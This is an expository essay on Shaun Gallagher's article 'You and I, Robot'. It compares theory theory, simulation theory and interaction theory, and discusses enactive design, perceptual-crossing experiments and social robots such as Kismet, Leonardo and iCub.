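# Shaun Gallagher's "You and I, Robot" on robots as social partners

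## The article and the theories of social understanding it compares

*You and I, Robot* is a six-page article by the philosopher Shaun Gallagher on how to design robots that interact socially with people. It appeared in the journal *AI & Society*, online in April 2012 and in print in December 2013. Gallagher considers several competing theories of social cognition, the ways in which people understand and respond to one another, and asks what each would mean for an engineer trying to build an autonomous social robot. Such a robot would interact with people in something like the way they interact with each other, without an operator controlling each move.

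Gallagher argues that whichever theory an engineer starts from, applying it in a working robot "will involve designing that robot on enactive principles". An enactive approach treats cognition as something an embodied agent does by interacting with its surroundings, rather than as a process inside the head that then directs the body.

This is a claim about design, and it leaves open whether a robot could be a genuine partner. An engineer could accept it and build a robot that passes the right tool at the right moment, yet still doubt that the robot understands anybody or counts as a partner in the way a colleague does. Much also depends on what "workable" means, since a robot museum guide and a robot nurse's assistant would have to meet quite different standards. The thesis as given here comes from the article's abstract, notes, keywords and reference list, and the fuller statements of the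 theories come from Gallagher's other writings.

### A hand reaching for a cup

Suppose Ana and Ben are at a kitchen table. Ana reaches for a cup, and Ben sees that she wants tea and slides the pot towards her. Theories of social understanding are meant to explain how Ben knows what she wants.

According to theory theory, Ben has learned or was born with a folk psychology, an everyday theory of how mental states cause behaviour, and he uses it to understand other people. One of its generalisations is that people who want a drink and believe there is one in front of them tend to reach for it. Ben sees the arm move, applies this generalisation and infers the desire and belief behind the movement. He need not notice that he is doing so. Some theory theorists attribute this inference to a mental module that all humans share and that runs involuntarily.

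The standard evidence for theory theory comes from the false-belief test. Gallagher (2008) describes the best-known version in *Understanding Others*. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly that she will look in the basket, while three-year-olds tend to say the box, where the marble is. Theory theorists conclude that the younger children do not yet grasp that a person can act on a false belief. The same reasoning applies in the kitchen. If Ben drained Ana's cup while she was out of the room, he can predict that she will still reach for it because she believes there is tea in it. Theory theory is most persuasive in cases like this, where the situation alone would suggest the wrong prediction.

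According to simulation theory, Ben uses his own mind as a model of Ana's instead of relying on generalisations. Gallagher quotes Alvin Goldman, a leading simulation theorist, who divides the procedure into three steps. Ben first creates pretend states in himself to match Ana's, such as thirst and the belief that the cup is full. He then feeds these into his own decision-making process, which produces a decision to pick up the cup. Finally, he assigns that decision to Ana. Goldman thinks that people simulate by default, though not always, and that other ways of reading minds develop from simulation.

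Few people notice themselves going through three steps when they see someone reach for a cup. Simulation theorists therefore also defend an implicit version, in which the motor system simulates unconsciously. They rely on mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. In *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, one of the studies most relevant to this version, Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005) scanned the brains of 23 volunteers while they watched short films. Some films showed a hand grasping a cup against an empty background, and others showed a table of tea things with no hand. In a third set, the hand grasped the cup at the table, which looked either ready for tea, suggesting that the person was going to drink, or finished with, suggesting that the person was clearing up.

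A region in the right inferior frontal cortex, in an area known to have mirror properties, responded more to the grasp at the table than to the grasp alone or the table alone. It also responded more to the drinking films than to the clearing-up films (p < 0.003), but its responses to the two tables without a hand did not reliably differ (p > 0.19). The experimenters told eleven volunteers just to watch and the other twelve to work out what the hand was going to do, and the region responded similarly in both groups. Iacoboni and colleagues concluded that the motor system automatically registers the "why" of an action as well as the "what".

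Gallagher accepts that mirror neurons may well contribute to understanding others, but he disputes that their firing is a simulation. He points out that simulation theorists themselves define simulating as using a model as an instrument and pretending that one's own states belong to someone else. Mirror neurons meet neither condition. The sight of the action sets them off, so nobody is using them as an instrument. They also fire for my grasp as they do for yours, so their firing does not indicate whose grasp it is, which leaves no room for pretence. Goldman and others fall back on dropping both conditions and calling any matching of one person's state to another's a simulation. Gallagher answers with a case where the states do not match. He watches someone pick up an insect with evident pleasure, feels disgust and makes a pushing-away gesture, yet understands the other person perfectly well.

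Part of this disagreement is about what the word "simulation" should cover, which brain scans can't settle. The teacup experiment has another limit that matters more for robots. Its volunteers watched a film of a hand that could not respond to them, and they could not see the person it belonged to. They were only observing, whereas Ben is taking part in the interaction because he has a teapot to pass.

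### Interaction theory

Gallagher's own view is interaction theory. Ben mostly doesn't need to infer or model Ana's intention, because he perceives it in the direction of her hand, her posture, her glance at the pot, and the cup and tea on the table. *Understanding Others* gives the example of a person reaching for a set of keys near a locked door. An onlooker gathers the intention "as much from the door and the keys", and from the person's bearing, as from any mental state the onlooker might postulate. Ben also takes part in the interaction. His hand may already be on the pot when Ana hesitates and tips the cup towards him, and her reach, which might have been the start of a drink, becomes a request for a refill. Gallagher thinks the back-and-forth of perceiving and responding constitutes the understanding in such cases, so it does not have to be complete in Ben's head before he moves.

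The disagreement with the other two theories is therefore over what they have in common. Both assume that minds lie hidden behind behaviour, that mind-reading (by inference or by simulation) is our main, everyday way of understanding people, and that the person doing the understanding is an observer. The child in the false-belief test is clearly an observer, since he or she never interacts with Sally or Anne. Gallagher adds that even the youngest non-autistic children who fail the test interact with the experimenter and tend to understand what he or she wants of them, which theory theorists tend to leave out.

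Interaction theory makes a modest claim about how directly we perceive other minds. Gallagher grants that behaviour is often ambiguous, that people conceal things and that perception can mislead. He also accepts that the rival theories describe some cases. If a supermarket cashier starts dancing on the counter, a customer may well begin to theorise or simulate. But he claims that such moments are exceptions, and that in most encounters we rely on what we can see, habit and a knowledge of how such situations go. In a note in *You and I, Robot*, he calls this store of bodily skills and familiar stories a "massive hermeneutical background", a phrase from the psychologist Jerome Bruner and D. A. Kalmar. Hutto and Gallagher (2008) put the case against the rivals most bluntly in *Understanding others through primary interaction and narrative practice*, where they call theory theory and simulation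 theory "both problematic and not needed".

A theory theorist can readily reply that Ben's insight feels immediate only because the inference behind it is fast and unconscious. Gallagher's appeal to everyday experience (we do not find ourselves consulting theories about the people we meet) does not answer this reply, and he uses it only against versions of the theories in which the theorising or simulating is conscious. Against the unconscious versions he needs other arguments, such as those about mirror neurons, and evidence that infants respond to other people's expressions and movements well before they could plausibly hold a theory. In *Inference or interaction* (2008) he adds that adults keep these early abilities and use them as their ordinary basis for understanding others.

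### What "enactive" means

Enactivism is broader than interaction theory, which concerns how people understand each other. It is a view of cognition in general, including how an animal finds food or a person catches a ball. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), drawing on phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience), biology, Buddhist thought and the behaviour-based robotics of Rodney Brooks.

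Gallagher's later book, *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* (2023), reduces the enactive approach to two points. First, perception consists in action that is itself guided by perception. Moving changes what one senses, which in turn shapes the next movement. Second, cognitive structures grow out of the sensorimotor patterns that recur in this loop. For example, according to research Gallagher cites, baseball outfielders catch a fly ball by running so that it stays stationary in their line of sight. They reach the right spot without calculating its trajectory. An engineer could design a robot to catch balls in this enactive way, or to build an inner model of the ball's flight, calculate where it will land and run there.

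Thompson and Varela later added three claims. The first is that explaining cognition requires the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how coupled things change together. The second is that traditional notions of representation and computation are inadequate for explaining cognition. The third is that it is a mistake to divide the mind into internal parts with separate functions, because the more natural divisions may cut across brain, body and world.

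One strand of enactivism requires much more. Varela had earlier worked with the biologist Humberto Maturana on the idea that a living thing continually produces the components that keep it going, and in doing so marks itself off from its environment. Because its survival is always precarious, some things in its surroundings are good for it and others bad, and on this view even the simplest cognition consists of registering such differences. A robot can run a loop of sensing and moving as well as a fielder can, perhaps better, but it is far less clear whether a machine that leaves the factory finished, and has nothing of its own at stake, could satisfy the biological strand. "Enactive principles" might mean either the loop or the biological account, and Gallagher's thesis demands far more of an engineer if it means the second.

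Even on the lighter reading, the thesis is surprising. Interaction theorists will welcome it, since Gallagher takes enactive perception to be the best model of how we perceive other people. But theory theory seems to fit naturally with inner models and stored representations, which enactivists want to do without. A robot built on that theory would seem to need a database of generalisations about minds and a program for drawing inferences from them. Gallagher has to show why its designer would also need enactive principles.

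### The Army project and the earlier papers

In a note to the article, Gallagher says that he is involved in a large robotics project, though his contribution is "in the distant theoretical background" and concerns the nature of gesture and whether engineers could build it into the way a robot communicates. His curriculum vitae lists a $775,000 grant for work on social cues and behaviours in human-robot collaboration from 2010 to 2014, with Randall Shumaker as principal investigator and Gallagher as a co-investigator. The Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance and General Dynamics funded the work. In the note, he also thanks a European Commission training network, Towards an Embodied Science of Intersubjectivity, for supporting his research on how people relate to one another.

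The University of Central Florida (UCF), where Gallagher then taught, announced the Alliance as a five-year, $63.2 million agreement with the US Army to develop robots that would work alongside soldiers. General Dynamics Robotic Systems led the eight partners, which included Boston Dynamics and Carnegie Mellon. Jon Bornstein of the Army Research Laboratory compared the planned robots to the dogs that soldiers already work with, and spoke of the need for an intuitive bond. The interest in gesture makes sense in this setting. According to *Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance*, a UCF page on the university's part in the work, the lack of viable two-way communication was one of the main obstacles to real teamwork between people and robots, particularly in places too noisy or visually confusing to rely on a single channel. This background doesn't count for or against Gallagher's argument,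 but it shows that the "social" robot of his project was a working member of a team rather than the companion or toy that the phrase may suggest.

Gallagher (2012) had already written about machines and social understanding in *Social cognition, the Chinese Room, and the robot replies*. The paper takes up John Searle's argument that a computer which shuffles symbols by rule understands nothing, and the reply that a computer with a robot's body might do better. Gallagher connects this dispute with the debate over social cognition and with the frame problem, roughly the difficulty of getting a machine to tell which facts are relevant to its task. He argues that all three problems have the same solution, an appeal to the background of know-how against which people act, and that theorists miss it because they look for the answer inside the head.

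*Social cognition and social robots* (2007), published five years earlier, is the closest forerunner of *You and I, Robot*. In it, Gallagher called it natural to ask how a robot designed on theory theory would differ from one designed on simulation theory. He set that question aside because he considered it much more critical to ask whether either theory explains human social understanding. He thought that neither did, nor any hybrid of the two, and acknowledged that this was still a minority opinion. He then outlined his interactive alternative and drew a few implications for robotics.

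An engineer who found Goldman convincing could read the 2007 paper, disagree with its account of human beings and keep designing robots the same way. "You and I, Robot" applies to that engineer too, because its conclusion about design is supposed to hold even for people who accept theory theory or simulation theory. This gives it a wider reach than the 2007 paper but makes its case harder to prove, since an argument meant to persuade a simulation theorist cannot take interaction theory as a premise.

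## What interaction theory counts as second-person interaction

Gallagher needs interaction theory to specify what a social robot would take part in, which he says is second-person interaction. In this kind of interaction, each party addresses the other and responds to what the other does. For example, Ben is not interacting with a stranger in this sense while he only watches her through a café window, but he is once she notices and raises an eyebrow and he looks away, embarrassed.

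### Objections to the rival theories

Gallagher quotes the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who endorses a comparison between attributing mental states in humans and echolocation in bats. On this view, attributing mental states is how we find our way around the social world. Gallagher objects that people rarely need to do it. A customer in a grocery store can see who the cashier is and what she is doing, which is enough for buying milk. Gallagher also thinks people don't usually stand aside to infer or simulate each other's mental states, because they are too busy responding to each other.

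Gallagher claims that people resort to mind-reading only when ordinary understanding breaks down. Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, grant that a diner can deal with a waiter without considering the waiter's beliefs, but they offer a first date as a counterexample. Each person keeps watching the other for signs of boredom or pleasure, even when the conversation is going well, because each cares what the other is feeling. Overgaard and Michael think something similar but milder happens among friends, family and colleagues.

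They also deny that the rival theories require a detached observer. Alison Gopnik, who thinks children form theories about minds much as scientists form theories about the world, looks for the origins of those theories in infants' interactions with people. Jane Heal, a simulation theorist, allows that we may perceive some mental states directly.

The evidence is mixed on whether taking part in an interaction helps people understand each other. Young children do better on false-belief tests that involve them in the action, but most five-year-olds pass when they only watch. People recognise joy and anger more easily in a face that is looking at them, and fear and sadness more easily in one that is looking away. Gallagher has good grounds for wanting psychologists to study people who are interacting, but weaker grounds for treating observation as an unusual way to understand someone.

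### Faces, objects and stories

Gallagher replaces theory and simulation with three layers of ability, which build on one another as a child grows up. The earliest is primary intersubjectivity, the developmental psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen's term for the face-to-face responsiveness of infants. A young baby coos when her father leans over the cot, pauses while he answers, and coos again. To do this she must pick out his face, sense that its movements express something, and time her own sounds and movements to fit, but she doesn't need the idea of a belief.

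Infants develop more of these abilities over their first year. At five to seven months, they can match the emotion in a voice to that in a face. At nine months they follow another person's eyes, and by ten or eleven months they can divide some continuous actions where one intention ends and the next begins. Gallagher also cites experiments in which newborns copied facial gestures, though other researchers have since disputed that finding.

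Secondary intersubjectivity also involves the things around the two people. Somewhere between nine and fourteen months, a child starts to look back and forth between an adult's eyes and whatever the adult is looking at, to check that they are both still attending to it. She learns to point at about the same age. She can now use objects and situations to make sense of what someone is doing. In an experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to work a toy. The children then picked it up and did what the adult had been trying to do, so they had understood the goal as well as the movements.

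A 2005 study by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon is a harder case for Gallagher. They reported that 15-month-olds seem to register other people's false beliefs, more than two years before children usually pass the Sally-Anne test. The infants noticed when someone's behaviour did not fit what that person had or hadn't seen. Gallagher answers that the infants only had to understand the person's actions in context, without attributing a hidden belief. His reading fits the data, but keeping track of who has seen what is already much of what theory theorists mean by attributing beliefs.

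The remaining layer is narrative competence, the ability to follow and tell stories in which people act for reasons. Suppose Ana gets up halfway through dinner and leaves without a word. Ben can't make sense of this from her expression or the half-eaten meal, but he knows that her father went into hospital that morning, and that story lets him understand why she left. Hutto and Gallagher think that narrative competence is a practical skill rather than a body of theory, and that children acquire it by hearing stories and talking about what the characters know, feel and want.

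Overgaard and Michael doubt that it can be only a skill. Real situations always differ from the stories, so a child who had only memorised stories could not cope with new cases. To do so, she would have to abstract general principles about how beliefs, desires and circumstances are related, which is just the kind of knowledge theory theorists attribute to her.

### Live and replayed mothers

In 1985 Lynne Murray and Trevarthen published an experiment that tested whether a baby who smiles at her mother is responding only to a pleasant face. They linked mothers and babies by live closed-circuit television with sound, and the babies interacted readily. Then they showed each baby a recording of her mother from an earlier live exchange. The mother was as expressive as before, but she was no longer responding to the baby. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007), in *Sensitivity to social contingency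 or stability of interaction?*, recount that the two-month-olds became distressed and withdrew. *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face* gives the age range in such studies as 6 to 12 weeks and adds that the babies happily re-engaged when live play resumed.

The replay is a stricter test than the better-known still-face experiment, in which a mother stops responding and looks at her baby with a neutral expression. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, babies from two months old reliably pay less attention and show less pleasure when this happens. But the blank face alone might cause that reaction, whereas in the replay the mother keeps smiling and talking and only the timing is wrong.

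Critics of Murray and Trevarthen suggested that the babies had grown fussier as the session went on. Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues addressed this objection in 1999 by testing two-month-olds with a live period, a replay and another live period, with no visible break between them. They also concluded that the babies could tell live interaction from a recording. Stormark and Braarud used the double-video method in 2004 with infants of two to four months, and Gallagher cites all three studies. However, Philippe Rochat and colleagues failed to replicate the original effect in 1998, so it remains uncertain how reliably babies this young notice the difference. The evidence for older children is easier to accept. *In the Living Room and Across the Screen* cites studies in which toddlers in their second year were more likely to play with and imitate a partner on live video than the same person in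 a recording.

Even if two-month-olds do notice, we still need to explain how. Some psychologists propose that babies have an innate module for detecting contingency, meaning whether events depend on their own actions. Di Paolo and colleagues suspected that part of the explanation lay in the exchange between the two people, and a much simpler experiment with adults gave them a way to explore this idea.

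### Two people on a line

Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart designed this experiment, known as perceptual crossing. Lenay and Stewart (2012) describe it in detail in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*. Suppose two participants, Ana and Ben, sit blindfolded in separate rooms. Each uses a mouse to move a cursor left and right along a shared virtual line, which is 600 pixels long and forms a loop. Whenever Ben's cursor crosses something, small pins press against a finger of his free hand. The tap feels the same whatever he has crossed.

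Ben may have crossed Ana's cursor, in which case she feels a tap too. He may have crossed a stationary object that only he can feel. Or he may have crossed Ana's shadow, an object that copies her cursor's movements from 50 pixels to one side. When Ben touches the shadow, only he feels a tap. The experimenters tell him that he will meet a fixed object, a moving object and his partner, but not how the moving object is connected to her. His task is to click whenever he thinks he has found Ana.

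Ten pairs took part. The researchers sorted each participant's clicks by what they had touched in the two seconds before, and compared the clicks with how often they touched each thing.

| What the participant touched | Share of taps | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Partner's shadow | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Stationary object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

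Two-thirds of the clicks were correct because participants seldom met the shadow. This doesn't show that they could recognise another person by touch, since per tap, they were at least as likely to click on the shadow as on the partner.

This is because people exploring by touch tend to reverse and go back over what they feel. When Ben and Ana cross, both turn back, cross again, and end up hovering around each other. When Ben crosses her shadow, only he turns back, while Ana keeps searching and her shadow moves with her. Lenay and Stewart conclude that the pair succeeds at a task the individuals fail. The pair can also make mistakes. If Ana is scanning a stationary object 50 pixels away from Ben, her shadow will repeatedly pass over him, and he is likely to click.

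In a second experiment, Lenay and Stewart replaced the taps with three sounds (a car horn, a lorry horn and a bicycle bell), one each for the partner, the fixed object and the moving object. They asked 20 people to work out which sound belonged to each. The share who correctly identified the partner's sound rose from 65% in the first two-minute session to 85% in the fourth. When the sounds let them tell the three apart, individuals could learn for themselves which one was responding to them.

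Later versions of the experiment have looked at what participants experience. *The Feeling Is Mutual* (2020) reports that a clearer sense of the other person was associated with mutual recognition, but not with one-sided recognition. *A Minimal Turing Test* (2020) cautions that a participant who only waits and watches could mistake a recording of a real interaction for a live partner, because the pattern of feedback might be identical. To find out whether the other is responding, a participant has to act and see what happens.

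### Simulated agents

Di Paolo and colleagues asked how much of this pattern very simple individuals could reproduce. They simulated pairs of agents on the same kind of line, each with touch sensors and a small artificial neural network that moved it left or right. They used a genetic algorithm to select networks that kept the two agents close together, rather than programming a strategy themselves. Such an algorithm repeatedly keeps the best performers and varies them at random.

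The first agents to evolve stopped at whatever they touched. Once the researchers added a short delay between touching something and sensing it, the agents that evolved scanned back and forth much as people do. These agents soon avoided getting caught by shadows, since a shadow moves away when its owner does. They had more difficulty telling the stationary object from another agent. Two agents that keep turning back towards each other meet at about the same spot every time, so each receives nearly the same signals as from a stationary object. The successful agents relied on contact with a stationary object lasting slightly longer, and Di Paolo and colleagues could trick them by making the object smaller.

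In a second simulation, closer to the double-video experiment, the researchers selected one agent for its ability to stay with a live partner and move away from a recording of that partner. In the live condition, the two agents kept finding each other despite random noise in their sensors, because each adjusted to the other's movements. A recording can't adjust, so the same noise broke up the coordination and the agent drifted away. The agent had no separate mechanism for checking whether its partner was responding.

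These agents show that individuals can behave differently with live and recorded partners without a contingency module, but not that babies lack one. Di Paolo and colleagues say that the agents are not models of human beings. The selection procedure also rewarded agents for leaving recordings, whereas the babies' distress still needs an explanation. Interaction theorists should also be cautious about the result because about ten artificial neurons per agent were enough to sustain a mutual, responsive exchange, and it is hard to believe that either agent understood the other. Mutual responsiveness may be necessary for second-person understanding, but it is hardly sufficient.

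### Whether interaction is part of social cognition

De Jaegher, di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, draw a much bolder conclusion from perceptual crossing. They distinguish contextual, enabling and constitutive roles that interaction can play in social cognition. Ben may read Ana better in the kitchen because she is facing him, which makes the interaction a contextual influence. Perhaps he could never have learned to read anyone if he had grown up alone, so interaction also enables his understanding. Few theory theorists or simulation theorists would deny either point.

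The constitutive claim is that an exchange like the one over the teapot is itself part of the understanding. De Jaegher and colleagues define a constitutive element as part of the processes that produce a phenomenon, present while it occurs. All such elements together are the phenomenon. De Jaegher and colleagues also hold that interaction can complement the mechanisms inside individuals and sometimes replace them.

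This view draws on the idea of participatory sense-making, that people create meaning together through the dynamics of their interaction. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, argue that the interaction process can take on a form of autonomy. For example, when two people trying to pass each other in a corridor keep stepping to the same side, their combined movements keep them both from getting past.

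Overgaard and Michael deny that perceptual crossing supports the constitutive claim. In their view, the experiment concerns social cognition only because the participants judge that they have met another person. The participants click just as readily on a shadow, with which they have no real interaction, so interaction can't be part of how they reach that judgement. It only gives them more opportunities to judge correctly. Overgaard and Michael suggest that the participants follow the simple rule that anything that moves is the partner.

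An interactionist might reply that what matters is judging correctly, and that the interaction explains why so many clicks were correct. In response, Overgaard and Michael imagine a variation in which participants get an electric shock whenever they stray too far from their partner. The shocks would probably also raise the share of correct clicks, but it would be absurd to call them part of anyone's social cognition.

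But they go too far in saying that the interaction does not influence participants' judgements. Lenay and Stewart found that people tend to click after feeling many taps in two seconds from something they cannot trace to one place. Such a run of taps usually comes from mutual scanning, so the interaction does affect the judgement. This shows only that the interaction has an influence, though, and the interactionists need to show that it is constitutive.

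Overgaard and Michael find the experiment with sounds more promising. They concede that interaction seems to be a constitutive part of how those participants detected that their partner was responding. But each participant still had to process the sounds and learn from them, so the interaction worked with individual processes rather than replacing them.

Gallagher has since defended the notion of constitution against critics who accuse enactivists of assuming that whatever is causally coupled to a cognitive process must be part of it. Gallagher (2018), in *New mechanisms and the enactivist concept of constitution*, responds that constitution should include causal relations without ruling out part-whole relations. On this view, the exchange over the teapot could be constitutive even though it consists of Ana and Ben causing each other to move. Gallagher would still need a principled way to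 exclude the electric shocks, which are also causes. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, criticizes the three-way division of roles and proposes a mechanistic account instead.

The evidence best supports the modest version of the claim, that interaction is sometimes part of social cognition, along with what goes on in each person's head.

### Criteria for second-person interaction

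The theory and the experiments together suggest these conditions:

- Both parties respond to each other while the exchange is going on. A recording of a mother fails this test however expressive she is, and so does a shadow on the line.
- Each can perceive meaning in the other's expressions, gaze or movements, and can act in ways that the other can perceive in turn.
- Once the exchange goes beyond face-to-face play, both can attend to the same objects and use the situation to interpret each other. Competence with narratives extends what they can understand, but infants interact without it.
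- Both help to steer the exchange, and neither determines its course alone. De Jaegher and colleagues also require both to be autonomous. On a light reading, this means that each controls its own part and can break off. On the biological strand of enactivism, each must also maintain itself and have needs of its own.

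## The argument that a workable social robot must be enactive

Gallagher's conclusion about design has to persuade engineers who reject his account of human beings. The article's abstract gives the conclusion without the steps. His other writings suggest the following argument, though the numbering and wording are not his:

1. A social robot is workable only if it can take part in second-person interaction with ordinary people.
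2. To take part, it must keep picking up what a person is doing from movement, gaze and surroundings, and respond while the person can still adjust to the response.
3. Rules about mental states do not give a robot this ability, because they apply only once something has picked out what the person is doing.
4. Simulating the person does not give it this ability either, because a simulation needs the same starting information.
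5. A robot has this ability only if its perception and action continually guide each other, which is what designing on enactive principles means.

It follows that engineers who want a workable social robot need enactive design, whichever theory they favour.

Someone who thinks that people constantly simulate each other could accept all five premises, since none of them is about how humans understand one another. But premise 1 is easy to dispute. A museum guide that recites the history of a painting and stops when the visitors walk off may do its job well with almost no back-and-forth. Gallagher could answer that such a machine is hardly a social robot, but that would make part of his conclusion true by definition. The argument is more interesting for tasks that clearly need back-and-forth, such as helping someone at a table.

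### Three robots and a cup

Suppose Ana has hurt her wrist and a robot arm has taken Ben's place in the kitchen. When she reaches for her cup, the robot might slide it closer, fill it, or stay out of the way.

A robot built on theory theory would consult what Gallagher (2007), in *Logical and phenomenological arguments against simulation theory*, calls "a kind of rule book". A discussion on a philosophy blog, *Simulation Theory and Robotics*, describes how this might work. Besides the instructions for its own decisions, the robot would have a separate program containing generalisations about minds and laws of logic. It would apply these to a description of Ana's circumstances to infer what she wants.

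To describe the scene, the robot has to classify Ana's movement as a reach rather than a stretch, and notice that the cup is empty and the plates are stacked for washing, while ignoring irrelevant facts such as the colour of the tablecloth. Rules about beliefs and desires don't select the relevant facts, and extra rules about relevance would raise the same question of when to apply them. This is the frame problem. The description can also go out of date while the robot is acting on it, for example if Ana sees the arm coming and pulls her hand back.

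An engineer could answer that a fast computer can update the description and rerun the inference many times a second. That would probably work much better, but the robot's movements and perceptions would then affect each other. This is the loop that Gallagher asks for, although it would still include rule-based inference.

A simulating robot would go through Goldman's three steps by running its own decision-making instructions on a description of Ana's circumstances, in what the blog discussion calls a "pretend" mode that does not move its arm. The engineer doesn't have to write rules of psychology for it, but the robot still needs the information about Ana before it can start. As Gallagher remarks, we have to observe other people's situations before we can imagine ourselves in them.

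The robot's control system may also be a poor model of Ana, since a robot arm can't be thirsty or have a sore wrist. Gallagher objects to simulation theory partly because it treats one's own experience as the standard for understanding everyone else's. Even a perfect simulation would only predict what Ana will do next, but the robot needs to act in a way that fits with her action, such as not lifting the cup when she is about to lift it.

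Tony Dardis, a participant in the blog discussion, asked whether the two machines really differ, since a program that calculates what the robot would do in Ana's place also looks like a theory of behaviour. Another participant replied that a robot simulates if it uses its own procedures to understand others, and theorises if it uses separate generalisations about minds, but doubted that the two could be distinguished sharply and uncontroversially. If Dardis is right, "whichever theory" covers fewer distinct designs than it appears to. Gallagher's argument still holds, because both programs need the same input.

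A coupled robot would adjust to Ana continuously without first concluding what she wants. As her hand slows, the arm slows. The arm brings the pot near and pauses, she tips the cup towards the pot, and the arm pours. If she draws back, the arm draws back too. The robot finds out what she wants partly from how she reacts to its movements.

But suppose that while Ana was out of the room, Ben soaked a paintbrush in her cup, leaving turpentine in it. When she comes back and reaches for the cup, the coupled robot helps her drink from it. To stop her, it would have to register that the contents have changed and that she didn't see it happen, which is the kind of ability that false-belief tests look for. So coupling isn't enough, and a rule book or a simulation could usefully supplement it. This is consistent with the argument, whose conclusion is only that enactive design is necessary for a workable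 robot.

### Kismet, Leonardo and iCub

Real robots mix these designs. Gallagher's reference list includes *Designing Sociable Robots*, a book by Cynthia Breazeal, who built an expressive robot head called Kismet at MIT in the late 1990s. Broz, Nehaniv and colleagues (2012) explain in *Interaction Histories and Short Term Memory* that Kismet used social cues, without any words, to regulate turn-taking with people. The turns emerged from the robot's internal drives and the cues it perceived in the other person. Kismet had no model of what anybody believed. It also did not learn, so practice with people did not improve its turn-taking.

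Leonardo, a later robot from Breazeal's group, is closer to Goldman's picture. *Simulation Theory and Robotics* reports that Leonardo's method of learning by imitation drew on simulation theory and on Meltzoff's work on infant mimicry. The post also quotes Robert Gordon, who originated simulation theory, calling the theory "probably the dominant architecture for designing social robots".

In a later demonstration, Leonardo kept a separate record of what each person nearby had seen, using its own systems for forming beliefs and choosing actions as a model of theirs. A man put a different snack in each of two boxes and left, and someone else swapped the snacks. When he came back and tried to open the wrong box, Leonardo worked out which snack he wanted and helped him get it, which the coupled robot in Ana's kitchen could not have done.

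Leonardo could do it only because it was also tracking the people and objects around it and who could see what. This fits Gallagher's claim that a simulating robot needs more than a simulation. It doesn't show that what the robot needs beyond simulation has to be enactive, because any robot must track people with its sensors, including one that stops to plan before every move.

Broz and colleagues set out to build a robot on enactive lines. They worked with iCub, a humanoid the size of a toddler, and had it learn turn-taking games of the sort that parents play with infants, such as peek-a-boo. While the robot acts, it stores short stretches of experience, consisting of its sensor readings and internal variables, along with the action it was performing and the reward it received. Reward comes from the human partner, who gives it by looking at the robot or acting in synchrony with it. To find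 past experiences that resemble the present one, the system uses an information distance:

d(X, Y) = H(X | Y) + H(Y | X)

Here H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about a reading X once Y is known. The distance between two readings is small when each largely predicts the other. The robot can then favour actions that drew attention in similar situations.

iCub didn't have to work out what its partner believed to learn such a game. However, Broz and colleagues found that it couldn't learn some kinds of turn-taking from rewards based only on the present moment. A robot that keeps still while its partner acts may be waiting its turn or ignoring the partner, and only the preceding few seconds show which. Adding a short-term memory of the interaction solved the problem.

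The result supports the idea that social robots need to respond to people's actions at the right time. But the design is less purely enactive than Thompson and Varela might like, since iCub gets its timing right by storing and consulting records of the past. A skilled experimenter played the human partner, so it is unclear how well the robot would do with a stranger.

### The massive hermeneutical background

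Ben can help Ana partly because he knows about kitchens, guests and tea. This knowledge is part of what Gallagher calls the massive hermeneutical (interpretive) background. Ben's bodily skills include pausing when Ana hesitates and telling from the speed of her hand that she is in a hurry. He knows from narratives and familiar scripts that hosts offer a second cup, and that a guest who has put her coat on probably doesn't want one.

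Gallagher thinks we rely a good deal on our surroundings to tell what is relevant. He borrows the psychologist James Gibson's idea of affordances, which holds that we see things in terms of their possible uses. Ben sees a full pot beside an empty cup as something to pour from, without first listing the properties of pots. An engineer who tried to write down all these possible uses as facts would face the frame problem again on a far larger scale.

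One commenter in the blog discussion thought software could not contain the encyclopaedic knowledge needed to interpret other people. Language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing, have made that doubtful. They can list many reasons why a guest might reach for an empty cup, and can often pick the most likely one from a description of the scene. They have acquired much of the narrative part of the background without a body or a childhood, which is a problem for Gallagher if he thinks only an agent that has lived among people can have it. The bodily part is harder to learn from text, because being able to describe how to pour for someone with a shaky hand isn't enough to move an arm at the right moment.

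### The autism sources

Gallagher's reference list also includes four works on autism. He probably uses them to show what social life is like for someone who relies on explicit rules. Baron-Cohen's *Mindblindness* (1995) presents autism as a difficulty in attributing mental states. Oliver Sacks's *An Anthropologist on Mars* (1995) includes a portrait of Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist. As a child, she saw other children exchange meanings so quickly that she wondered whether they were telepathic. As an adult, she told Sacks that she could infer these signals with great intellectual effort but could not perceive them. The other two works are a conference discussion of theory of mind "from an autistic perspective" by Blackburn and three co-authors, and a paper in which Dan Zahavi and Josef Parnas criticise theory-theory accounts of autism.

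In *Understanding Interpersonal Problems in Autism* (2004), Gallagher had already argued that theory theorists explain autism badly because they explain non-autistic understanding badly. Grandin's account would fit his argument, because she describes doing deliberately what theory theorists think everyone does, and she finds it laborious. A robot that relies on explicit rules might have the same trouble keeping up with social interaction.

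But Grandin has a body and a lifetime of dealing with people and animals, so we can learn little from her experience about a machine that has only rules. Her account, retold by Sacks, is also just one person's and can't represent autistic people in general. LaCroix (2026), in *Autistic people are not mind blind*, rejects the "mind blind" picture outright and argues that it has shaped research and public opinion for decades on weak and inconsistent evidence. He criticised such explanations at greater length in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* (2023). Long, Catmur and Bird (2025) argue in *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism* that it is oversimplified, and contrary to existing evidence, to claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind.

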